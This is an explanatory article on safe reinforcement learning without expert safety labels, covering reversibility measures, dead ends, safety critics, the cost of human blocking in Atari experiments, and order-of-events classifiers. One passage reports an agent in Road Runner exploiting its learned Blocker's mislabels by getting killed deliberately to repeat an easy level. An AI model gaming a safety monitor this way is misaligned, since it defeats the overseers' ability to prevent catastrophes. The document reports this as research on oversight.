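# Safe reinforcement learning without expert safety labels: using reversibility and recoverability to avoid irreversible harm

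## What makes an action irreversible, and why does that matter for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting, observing the results and collecting numerical rewards. Over many attempts, it comes to prefer actions that lead to higher rewards, without being shown which actions are right. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep the agent from causing harm during or after learning. Most of its methods rely on safety labels, which come from outside the agent and mark a state or action as safe or unsafe. A designer may write them as a formula, or an expert may add them to data by hand. A smaller family of methods tries to do without most of these labels by using a signal the agent can sometimes work out for itself, which is whether it can return to its previous state after an action.

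### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A robot arm works at a table with one mug, which can be at the centre of the table, at the edge, or on the floor. When the mug is at the centre, the robot can push it or leave it alone. A push knocks it onto the floor with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves it to the edge. When the mug is at the edge, the robot can pull it back or leave it alone. A pull returns it to the centre with probability 0.9, and otherwise the mug falls. The arm cannot reach the floor, so a mug that lands there stays there.

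A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their sum, with every later reward shrunk by one more factor of a discount γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview by Kevin Murphy, describes two roles for the discount factor γ. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite even when the task never ends. It also favours earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

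The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy could act optimally without further learning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

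Q-learning, which Chris Watkins developed in 1989, estimates those numbers from experience. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in state s′ and adjusts its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and its previous one. The step size α sets the fraction of that difference added to the previous estimate in each update.

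Suppose the mug robot's reward is carelessly chosen, so that it receives 1 each time a push leaves the mug standing at the edge and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every estimate starting at zero, a successful first push raises Q(centre, push) to 0.5. The robot then pulls the mug back. This brings no reward, but it returns the mug to the centre, where the highest estimate is now 0.5, so Q(edge, pull) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. On the second push the mug falls. Q(centre, push) drops to 0.25, and learning stops because the mug is no longer within reach.

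Better knowledge would not have saved the mug. Solving this small process exactly gives the centre a value of about 1.92 under the best policy, against 5.26 if the mug could never fall, so the values include the pushes the robot loses when the mug is gone. Pushing is still worth more than leaving the mug alone, so the best policy pushes and pulls until the mug is on the floor. Irreversible loss enters a Q-value only as lost reward, and the robot here gets no reward for keeping the mug unbroken.

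Q-learning is a model-free method, so it estimates what the actions are worth without estimating the 0.2 or the 0.9. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes a model-based agent as one that first uses its samples to build a model of the transitions and rewards, then uses the model to help find a policy. An agent with a good model can search for a way back before it acts, whereas a model-free agent must already have learned something about ways back from earlier experience.

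### Why trial and error needs second chances

After the second push, somebody has to pick up the mug. This work is easy to overlook because most training runs in episodes. Each episode ends at a terminal state or a time limit, and the world then goes back to a starting state for the next one. In a simulator that takes one command, but with a real robot it usually takes a person. Returning the world to a starting state from outside is called a hard reset. Episodic training typically needs one every few hundred steps, which *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes as extensive outside intervention. The paper's recurring example is a robot arm that pushes an object off a table.

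Resets matter so much because the agent has to explore. An action that looks poor may be good, and the agent can only find out by trying it. The simplest remedy is to act at random some small fraction of the time. Other methods give the agent a bonus reward for trying unfamiliar things. One of these, R-MAX, adds the largest reward available anywhere in the process to every transition that the agent does not yet know well. Such algorithms have strong guarantees, but Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that these guarantees assume the agent can get from any state to any other, or, informally, that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A robot helicopter that has crashed while learning to fly cannot recover on its own, so the guarantees do not apply.

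A robot needs at least a few dozen pushes and pulls of the mug to get decent estimates of the 0.2 and the 0.9. Each round trip leaves the mug on the table with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the probability that it is still there after ten round trips is only 0.72¹⁰, or about 4 percent.

According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, nearly all of learning theory assumes that mistakes are recoverable. Work on reinforcement learning commonly assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that someone resets the agent at the start of each episode. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, identify a less obvious form of the assumption, in which some analyses compare the agent with a reference policy only on the states the agent actually visits. This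 comparison leaves out whether the reference policy would have led to better states. An agent that has caused an irreversible catastrophe therefore scores perfectly from then on, because no action still open to it would lead to a better result.

If we drop the assumption without replacing it, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which the agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't observe beforehand which is which. It would see the same thing if the two actions were swapped, so a rule that picks correctly in one world picks wrongly in the other, and a coin toss picks wrongly half the time in both. Their solution is to give the agent a mentor it can ask.

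This argument also applies to reversibility. If the agent has never seen anything like the two actions, it cannot know which one can be reversed. It needs information from sources such as earlier episodes in which somebody cleaned up, similar states, or a simulator. The hope is that judging reversibility from such sources is easier than judging whether an expert would call an action safe, and requires fewer people.

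### How far an action can be undone

Some cases are plain. A dropped glass shatters, and a dropped rubber ball comes back up. Most of what a robot does lies in between, and for that one needs a number. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a in state s within K steps as

$$\varphi_K(s,a) = \sup_{\pi}\; p_\pi\big(s \in \{s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+K}\}\;\big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big)$$

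Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a policy π. There is some probability that s appears again among the next K states, and the "sup" (supremum) is the highest such probability over all policies. With no limit on the number of steps, this value is called simply the degree of reversibility, φ(s, a). An action is reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0.

After the push from the centre, the next state is either the edge or the floor, so φ₁ = 0. Two steps allow one pull, so φ₂ = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Further steps don't raise this probability, because every failure is a fall and the agent can't try again after a fall. The push therefore has a degree of reversibility of 0.72, which makes it neither reversible nor irreversible in the strict sense. Every action has to be one or the other only in a deterministic world, where each action has a single fixed result.

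K sets how much effort an undo may take, so the choice of K can change whether an action counts as reversible. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but never pull them. The player has just pushed a box against a wall and can still undo the push, but doing so takes at least five separate movements, 17 actions in all. The push scores 0 with K = 10 and 1 with no limit.

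The supremum describes the best conceivable policy, and the agent's own policy may be much worse, so Grinsztajn and colleagues also define the degree of reversibility for a fixed policy. If the mug robot never pulls, its push has a degree of 0 under its own policy. If it instead pulls or waits with equal probability at each step once the mug is at the edge, the degree is 0.36 within two steps and 0.72 in the long run. An agent that learns reversibility scores from its own experience starts from something like these policy-dependent numbers and has to infer the supremum from them.

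The degree of reversibility depends on whether the agent can return to the state it started from, not on whether that state was good. Pulling the mug back from the edge has a degree of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the same as pushing it there. Once the mug is on the floor, every action the robot takes has degree 1, because every action leaves the mug where it was. A check on single actions would therefore flag nothing in the one state where the harm is already done, so the field also needs concepts that apply to states and to whole processes.

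### Where the agent can still get to

The broadest of these concepts, strong connectivity, describes the whole process. Xie and colleagues call a Markov decision process strongly connected if, for every pair of states, some policy has a non-zero probability of getting from the first to the second. Moldovan and Abbeel require probability 1 and call the process "ergodic". The two conditions are equivalent when there are finitely many states, because an agent that has some chance of reaching the target from wherever it lands will eventually reach it if it keeps trying. The word "ergodic" is best avoided because other papers use it for a stricter condition. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) requires that every fixed policy can lead from any state to any other. A process in which the agent can choose to stay still fails this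 condition, even though it may be strongly connected.

The mug's world is not strongly connected, because the mug can move both ways between the centre and the edge but cannot get back up from the floor. A state is irreversible if the agent cannot return from it to its starting region without outside help, and reversible otherwise. If the mug starts at the centre, the edge is a reversible state and the floor is an irreversible one. This yes-or-no label does not show how reliable the way back is, so the edge would count as reversible even if pulling succeeded one time in a thousand.

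Often, an agent doesn't need to return to exactly the same state. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, accept a return to within a fixed distance of the earlier state. More generally, a state is recoverable if some policy reaches a chosen set of acceptable states from it, whether or not that set includes the earlier state. The mug at the edge of the table needs no recovering if any position on the table is acceptable, but if only the centre is, the robot can recover it with probability 0.9. Someone has to choose the acceptable states, which reintroduces a little expert judgement about safety.

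Moldovan and Abbeel call an exploration policy δ-safe if, when someone stops the experiment at a random or preset time, some return policy can bring the agent back to a particular home state with probability at least δ. If the agent pushes once and is then recalled, it can get home with probability 0.72, which meets a required level of 0.7 but not 0.75. If it pushes, pulls and pushes again before the recall, the probability falls to about 0.52, even though each push is the same. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude from a similar example that safety has to be defined for policies, not for individual states or actions, because the number of visits matters as well as the places visited. This is a problem for any method that judges one action at a time, as most practical methods do.

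A dead end is worse than a state with no exact return, because from a dead end a bad final outcome is certain whatever the agent does. For tasks with a goal, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state s where P*(s) = 0. P*(s) is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the goal from s. If the goal is for the mug to still be on the table at the end of the day, the floor is a dead end but the edge is not. The robot may fail to bring the mug back to the centre from the edge, but it can leave the mug there, so P* is 1.

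Unlike reversibility, dead ends depend on the goal. Kolobov and colleagues distinguish processes in which the agent can avoid dead ends entirely from those in which it cannot. If the goal is to keep the mug on the table, the robot can avoid a dead end by not pushing it. If the goal is to deliver the mug to somebody sitting at the edge, no policy succeeds with probability greater than 0.8, so some risk of a dead end is unavoidable. Standard planning methods for goal-directed tasks assume that some policy reaches the goal from every state with certainty, and value iteration, the most basic of them, fails to converge without this assumption. When dead ends are unavoidable, somebody has to decide how large a penalty to assign them. Kolobov and colleagues contrast a traveller who may miss a concert and lose the price of the ticket with climbers on Everest, for whom the penalty has no upper limit.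 Every policy then has an infinite expected cost for the climbers, so comparing expected costs is useless, and the sensible criterion is to maximise the chance of success first and save money second.

Finally, a positive invariant set is a set of states that the agent never leaves once it enters. The floor on its own is one. Such a set isn't necessarily bad, since a goal state that ends the task for good is also positive invariant. The set of all dead ends is always positive invariant, because a state that can lead to one with some chance of reaching the goal has some chance itself, and so isn't a dead end.

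Pflueger and Everett use this concept in a short argument. Assume that the unsafe states form a positive invariant set. Suppose the agent is in a safe state x, considers an action that would take it to x′, and can find a way from x′ back to x. If x′ were unsafe, every state reached from it would also be unsafe, including x. Since x is safe, x′ must be safe too. Finding a way back therefore proves that x′ is safe, without anyone having to specify what makes a state unsafe. The proof depends on the assumption about unsafe states, which holds for the mug if "unsafe" means "on the floor". It fails if the mug's owner already considers the edge unsafe, because the robot can reach that state and come back.

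| | Mug at centre | Mug at edge | Mug on floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of having the mug at the centre, now or later | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reversible state, if the mug starts at the centre | yes | yes | no |
| Recoverable, if anywhere on the table is acceptable | yes | yes | no |
| Dead end, if the mug should end the day on the table | no | no | yes |
| Part of a positive invariant set smaller than the whole process | no | no | yes |

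The last four rows place the boundary in the same spot only because of the example chosen. They would differ if the table had a hole in it with a dishwasher rack underneath, out of the arm's reach. A mug in the rack cannot come back, so the rack is an irreversible state and forms a positive invariant set. If the task is to clear the table, the rack is also the goal.

### "Don't do things you can't undo"

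These definitions matter for safety because what an agent can undo is usually harmless. Robotics researchers used a version of this idea well before it appeared in deep reinforcement learning. In *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo* (2007), Maarja Kruusmaa, Yuri Gavshin and Adam Eppendahl speculated that the most undesirable actions in the real world, such as those that damage the robot or its surroundings, have irreversibility in common. A designer could then replace a list of prohibitions (no collisions, no falls) with one principle that explains them. For example, falling down the stairs is bad because the robot does not know how to climb back up. Gavshin's doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions* (Gavšin, 2011), reprints the paper and builds on it.

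They tested it on a Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot about 7 cm across with eight proximity sensors. The robot had a few simple moves, each with a supposed opposite, such as a short step forward and a short step back. It would make a move, make the opposite move, compare its sensor readings with the starting ones, then make one random move and begin again. In open space the readings matched. When the robot drove into a wall, its motors stalled but its wheel counters registered a full step, so the step back left it farther from the wall than before and the proximity readings no longer matched. A collision therefore showed up as a failed reversal, without anyone having told the robot what a collision was.

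Kruusmaa and colleagues then used these records to predict which moves would end in a collision. They compared this method with a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that received an explicit penalty of −5 for each collision. When the robot moved only back and forth, both methods predicted about 80 percent of outcomes correctly within 200 to 300 steps. When it could also turn, both levelled off after roughly 1,900 to 2,100 steps. The algorithm with the penalty learned slightly faster in the smaller, more cramped of the two enclosures, but it also received feedback at every step, while the reversibility method could test a reversal only at every third step.

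That is a good result for a method that had no collision signal. But it is weak evidence for the premise, because it comes from one small robot among walls, where the only possible mishap was one that a failed reversal happens to reveal. The runs also contain a small counterexample. The wheels occasionally got stuck on the uneven floor, and since a stuck robot ends every attempted move where it began, all its actions looked perfectly reversible. The predictions of "no collision" were then wrong, because the motors were stalling. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that the method needs explicit pairs of actions and their reversals, which become hard to collect in large environments.

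Inferring that reversible actions are safe requires every harm to be irreversible. If the agent can reverse a harmful action, the check will allow it. The converse, that everything irreversible is harmful, is false, as Gavšin shows with the example of a vacuum cleaner, which is meant to remove dirt irreversibly. A robot that treats every irreversible action as dangerous becomes less useful, not less safe, because it will refuse work it ought to do. Gavšin expects a robot with no other principle to do nothing in most environments, so he has the designer's own rules decide first and uses the reversibility check only in situations that no rule covers. Even there, the check works only as well as the assumption that every harm is irreversible fits the environment. Improving the robot's ability to reverse its actions does not make that assumption true.

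## What do safety labels cost?

Somebody has to supply the rules that Gavšin applies first. For the mug robot, a designer could write a constraint, such as "the mug must stay at least 70 cm above the ground". Somebody could label each recorded camera image as safe or unsafe to produce a hand-labelled dataset. A person could stand by the table and stop the arm before a bad push. The robot could have a safety oracle, a source that gives the correct safety label for any state on request. Or the owner could look at the table in the evening and give one verdict on the whole day.

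According to Pflueger and Everett, written constraints and hand-labelled data can both be inaccurate or slow to produce. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses an oracle that answers only between episodes, so the agent never has to wait for an answer mid-movement. The oracle labels an action in a given state only as safe or unsafe, because people find that easier than giving a number.

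### A label at every step

Methods that get a label at every step show what labels can buy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, developed one called SQRL, short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning". An indicator I(s) is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the agent receives it in every state it visits. SQRL uses these labels to train a second Q-function, the safety critic, which predicts future constraint violations instead of future rewards:

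$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

An unsafe state scores 1. In any other state, an action's score is the expected score of what comes next, multiplied by the discount factor γ_safe. Without the discount, the score would be the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

Suppose only the floor is unsafe for the mug, γ_safe is 0.7 (the paper's default) and the robot leaves the mug alone after its next move. A push from the centre then scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and a pull from the edge scores 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. SQRL blocks any action that scores above a threshold, 0.1 by default, so the robot may pull but not push. If every action scores above the threshold, the robot takes the one with the lowest score. The shrinking also limits how far ahead the critic can detect danger. A fall that is certain to happen in seven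 steps scores 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, which is low enough for the action to be allowed.

Srinivasan and colleagues first trained the critic where failures were tolerable, then used it to restrain the agent on a harder task. The first phase took 50,000 steps for a small navigation problem, 500,000 for a four-legged robot and 1,000,000 for a robot hand that turns a cube. All three were simulations, so nobody had to label the steps by hand. At 0.8 seconds per label, a person would have needed 222 hours to label the steps for the cube task. On the harder task, the four-legged robot fell about 5 percent of the time during learning, about a third as often as an agent without the critic.

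*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) moves part of the trial and error into a learned model. An engineer using its method, SMBPO ("safe model-based policy optimization"), specifies which states are unsafe. The agent uses the model to simulate ten steps of its policy from states it has already visited. During training, SMBPO treats an unsafe state as one the agent never leaves, with a penalty of C at every step.

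The engineer does not have to mark the dead ends from which a violation is unavoidable, such as a car already going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. Planning ahead reveals them if the violation always follows within some number of steps H*. The penalty only has to be large enough. An agent that takes an unsafe action collects at best the maximum reward for H* steps and then −C forever, while an agent that stays safe collects at worst the minimum reward forever. Safe actions therefore always have the higher Q-value if

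$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the penalty C must exceed about 0.11 per step. With H* = 100, it must exceed 1.73, because discounting reduces penalties that come later. This result holds for deterministic worlds, so it does not cover the mug example, where outcomes are random. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes but do not test it.

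On four simulated walking and running tasks, SMBPO earned rewards similar to or higher than those of model-free safe methods, with a fraction of their violations. But it needs far more safety labels than the agent takes real steps, because nine tenths of each training batch consists of imagined states, and SMBPO has to check each one against the unsafe set. A person could not label states that fast, so SMBPO uses a formula as its safety oracle. This formula is easy to write for a condition like "the robot has fallen over".

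### Hours of watching

When no formula exists, a person has to watch the agent. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured how long that takes in three Atari games, each with certain outcomes defined as catastrophic. In Pong, for example, it was catastrophic for the agent to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. For about the first four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game, blocked each catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. The agent also received a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over.

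With this scheme the agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without a single catastrophe. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. Saunders and colleagues broke the human time down as follows:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here C is the total time (not the penalty in SMBPO), t_human is the time per label, N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t_human was 0.8 seconds, N_cat was 120 and ρ was 166, so C was a little over four hours.

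ρ rises as the agent improves, so collecting examples of its mistakes takes longer. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ was around 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the relevant rooms, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee it.

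These extrapolations date from 2017 and are based on agents that learned very slowly. An agent that explores more efficiently would reach the ledges sooner, but it might also learn to avoid them sooner, which Saunders and colleagues warn can increase the human time needed. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which trains a second agent to decide when to step in on a robot, notes that in systems with human takeovers, the operator generally still has to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction.

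### Late, wrong or impossible to write down

Human oversight also fails when the environment changes too fast for a person to follow. Saunders and colleagues put the lower limit at 0.1 seconds per observation, which rules out inherently fast tasks. They also chose only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment. In Pong, by contrast, the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, so the overseer would have to understand the game well enough to foresee the loss and block the error.

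Even a few wrong labels can matter, because the agent may learn to exploit the Blocker's errors. An early Blocker for Road Runner worked well for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to score more points by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, which made it repeat an easy level. The Blocker failed to recognise this as a catastrophe. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

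Labelling for a while, penalising the agent and then stopping did not work when Saunders and colleagues tried it. They gave agents large penalties for catastrophes without blocking them, and the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the network periodically forgot what it had learned about the penalty as it went on learning, and had to repeat the mistake to relearn it. The Blocker therefore had to stay on permanently.

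Some constraints are hard to write down even for people who recognise a violation when they see one. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a car that leaves its lane, which is acceptable at low speed to avoid a pothole but not at high speed on a clear road. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but no fixed limit on it separates the two cases. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a partial remedy. The designer supplies only a template for the constraint and the algorithm learns the rest, but the algorithm still needs an expert to label safe and unsafe trajectories by hand.

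Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) used labelled data from an agent that had learned without any constraint. This does no harm in a simulator, but with real mugs every unsafe example is a broken mug, unless a person blocks the action in time. The 120 Pong examples were all unsuccessful attempts.

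### One verdict for many steps

If labels are expensive because there are so many steps, an evaluator can judge many steps at once, but it is then difficult to work out which of them caused a bad verdict. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) cut each trajectory into segments and have an evaluator mark a segment unsafe if any state in it was unsafe. Their method gives every state the label of its segment and trains a classifier on those labels. With enough data, a state's estimated safety is the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments, and the method treats the state as unsafe if that share is below one half.

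Feedback on many steps at once can make a safe state count as unsafe, but never the reverse. The mug starts every day at the centre of the table. If it ends up on the floor on six days out of ten and the owner judges whole days, the centre gets a safety score of 0.4 and counts as unsafe. This makes the agent too cautious, and only feedback on single steps is guaranteed to remove the error.

On seven simpler tasks, labeling whole trajectories was enough, and the evaluator judged between about 650 and 4,200 trajectories per task. For driving and for tasks with small obstacles, Chirra and colleagues went back to labeling one-step segments. In one of these tasks, a script used the true costs to judge 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, producing 7.9 million labels. At Saunders and colleagues' 0.8 seconds per label, a person would need 73 days of nonstop work to do the same.

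Low and colleagues' method, TraCeS, avoids copying the verdict to every step. A network reads the trajectory in order and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the estimated probability that no violation has happened yet:

$$\hat P(\text{no violation by step } t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \hat P_k^{\Delta}$$

If five steps get the factors 1, 1, 0.2, 1 and 1, their product gives the whole trajectory a 0.2 probability of being acceptable, and only the third step lowers it. Training adjusts the factors until the products match the verdicts. The negative logarithm of each factor then serves as that step's cost (1.6 for the third step), and a standard constrained learning algorithm keeps the expected total cost low.

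The product can only fall, because Low and colleagues assume that later actions cannot undo a violation. A violation still counts even if the robot reverses its physical effects. For example, if the owner forbids mugs at the edge of the table, a mug that was there still counts as a violation after the robot pulls it back to the centre.

The TraCeS experiments covered 12 simulated tasks. An episode broke the constraint if the agent exceeded a speed limit or left its permitted area on more than 25 steps, but the agent received neither the rule nor the 25-step threshold. A script judged whether episodes broke the constraint, except in the last row of the table below.

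| Feedback | Labelled trajectories per run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict every 5 or 20 steps | 2,627 to 8,832, depending on the task | Average within the limit on all 12 tasks |
| The same, with a cap | 1,000 | Within the limit on all 12, with lower rewards |
| The same, with 20 percent of verdicts wrong | 1,000 | Within the limit on 1 of 4 tasks |
| One verdict at the end | 5,000 | Within the limit on 2 of 4 tasks |
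| A person judging whether a simulated runner fell | 100 | No fall in 20 of 30 test runs |

The good results in the top two rows used more than one verdict per trajectory. A 1,000-step episode with a verdict every 20 steps has 50 verdicts, so the 2,749 labelled trajectories for the HalfCheetah task contain about 137,000, still far fewer than the 10 million training steps. These counts exclude an existing labelled dataset on which the network trained beforehand. In a separate test on four tasks, TraCeS worked without that dataset but earned less reward.

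With a single verdict at the end, runs on HalfCheetah spent an average of about 51 steps over the line, twice the limit. In the human study, TraCeS did better than Chirra and colleagues' method, which avoided a fall in half of the test runs, but the study is too small to settle much. TraCeS learns from violations, so it does not prevent them early in training, as Low and colleagues acknowledge.

### A checklist for "label-free" methods

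Methods based on reversibility are meant to work without even these verdicts. That claim needs checking, because an agent can get information about safety from sources that nobody counts as labels. A method that relies on such implicit supervision can still be useful, but somebody has already done part of the work of specifying what is safe. Five questions help to identify implicit supervision.

1. Does the episode end when the agent fails? Somebody then had to write a test for failure, and the agent can learn from the loss of all later rewards. Violations ended the episode in the experiments with both SQRL and SMBPO.

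2. Does the reward include a penalty for failure, or a bonus for avoiding it? Simulated walking tasks often pay a constant "alive bonus" for every step on which the robot stays up. Thomas and colleagues removed it from three of their tasks because it implicitly encodes the safety objective. A penalty can also come from a person's behaviour: *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier method, RLIF, that turns the start of each human intervention into a negative reward. Xie and colleagues penalise states that a learned classifier judges irreversible, so there one has to ask how many labels the classifier needed.

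3. Does the agent receive a reward for getting back to the start? A backward policy, trained to return to the starting region, usually learns from one. Somebody chose that region and wrote the test for having reached it.

4. Did learning begin with demonstrations or other recorded data? An expert's demonstrations show which states the expert avoids, and recorded accidents show which ones to fear. Recovery RL, a method with a separate policy for getting out of danger, starts from such offline data, as Thomas and colleagues point out.

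5. Does a simulator encode what failure is? Pflueger and Everett deliberately use the constraints implicit in a simulator in place of hand-made labels. The result then depends on what the programmers included. If glasses in the simulator cannot break, the robot can pick up a dropped glass and put it back, and a reversibility check will approve the drop.

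## Can an agent learn from its own experience what cannot be undone?

The order of events in a recording of an agent's behaviour is a label that nobody had to supply. Ferret explains the idea behind *There Is No Turning Back* with films of a glass and a rubber ball, each dropping off a table many times. In the films of the glass, the whole glass always comes before the pieces. The ball bounces, so it is at table height after it was on the floor about as often as before. If two events always occur in the same order, there is probably no way back from the later one to the earlier one.

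### Learning which came first

Grinsztajn and colleagues call the quantity they estimate precedence. For two states s and s′ that occur in the same trajectory, it is

$$\psi_\pi(s,s') = \Pr\big(t' > t \;\big|\; s_t = s,\ s_{t'} = s'\big)$$

Here t and t′ are randomly chosen times at which an agent following policy π was in s and in s′. A value near 1 means that s nearly always comes first, and a value near 0 means that s′ does. Near 0.5, there is no consistent order.

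With only three mug positions, the robot could estimate ψ by counting. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network to guess the order instead:

1. Pick two observations from one trajectory, no more than w steps apart.
2. Shuffle them, and record whether the shuffle swapped them.
3. Feed both through the same network, which turns each into a list of numbers. A further network takes the two lists together and outputs the probability that the first observation is the earlier one.
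4. Compare this probability with the recorded order, and adjust both networks to make the right answer more probable.

After training, the method treats an agent's step from observation x to observation x′ as irreversible if ψ(x, x′) exceeds a threshold β. A threshold close to 1 flags only steps whose two observations practically always occur in the same order, while one just above 0.5 also flags steps that are merely hard to reverse.

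Limiting the guessing game to events within the window w keeps it useful, because events further apart tend to be either trivial or impossible to order. But Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object in *Learning to Undo* that a fixed window misses returns to an earlier state that take many steps.

The recording also has to stop at every hard reset. If it kept running while somebody picked up the mug, it would sometimes show the mug on the floor and then at the centre of the table, so a fall would look reversible.

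### A number that rises with time

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, had already used the same asymmetry in a different way. Their work became a conference paper in 2020 under the title *Learning the Arrow of Time for Problems in Reinforcement Learning*. They give each state a single number h(s), called its potential, and train a network to make that number rise along trajectories. A penalty on large changes keeps it from growing without limit:

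$$\max_h\; \mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t))^2\big]$$

Suppose the agent moves between two states, and a share p of those moves go from the first to the second. A gap of Δ between the states' potentials contributes (2p − 1)Δ − λΔ², which is largest at Δ = (2p − 1)/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, this gap is 1 for a one-way change, 0.5 for a change that goes forward three times in four, and 0 for one that goes both ways equally often.

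Rahaman and colleagues tried this on a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell held a vase with probability one half, and the agent broke any vase it walked into. They trained the network on 4,096 trajectories of 128 random moves. The potential stayed level while the agent walked around and jumped by roughly the same amount whenever a vase broke, so it in effect counted broken vases. A precedence classifier cannot do this, because its output is a probability and stays close to 1 whether one vase has broken or many.

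They then trained an agent to reach a goal on this grid and subtracted a penalty from its reward at each such jump. The agent broke fewer vases but also reached the goal less often. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since the set-up didn't guarantee a vase-free route to the goal.

Other tests showed limits that also apply to precedence. A simulated car on a frictionless hill rolls up and down forever, and each motion is as likely as its reverse, so the potential was flat and useless. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the observations, the network relied on it, and every step appeared slightly irreversible, though the jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. A precedence classifier could order any two observations by using such a clock. Its answers would be technically correct, because a state that includes the time never recurs, but they would not help protect vases.

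The methods differ mainly in where their data come from. Rahaman and colleagues use random behaviour because a skilled policy can reverse the usual order of events. In their example, a recording of someone practising kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery, would show broken bowls before whole ones, so a network trained on it might give broken bowls the lower potential. Random actions almost never mend a bowl, but Grinsztajn and colleagues criticise the method because such actions also almost never get far into a difficult task. Their own classifier can be trained alongside the agent on the agent's current behaviour, so its data also include later parts of the task, but its estimates then also reflect the agent's habits.

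### What the order of events proves

To get from the order of states to the reversibility of actions, Grinsztajn and colleagues define the empirical reversibility of action a in state s as

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[\psi_\pi(s',s)\big]$$

The agent takes the action and lands in some state s′. The score is the probability that s′ comes before s in a trajectory containing both, averaged over the states where the action might lead. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this score is at least half the true probability φ_π(s, a) that the agent, following its own policy, returns to s:

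$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \ge \frac{\varphi_\pi(s,a)}{2}$$

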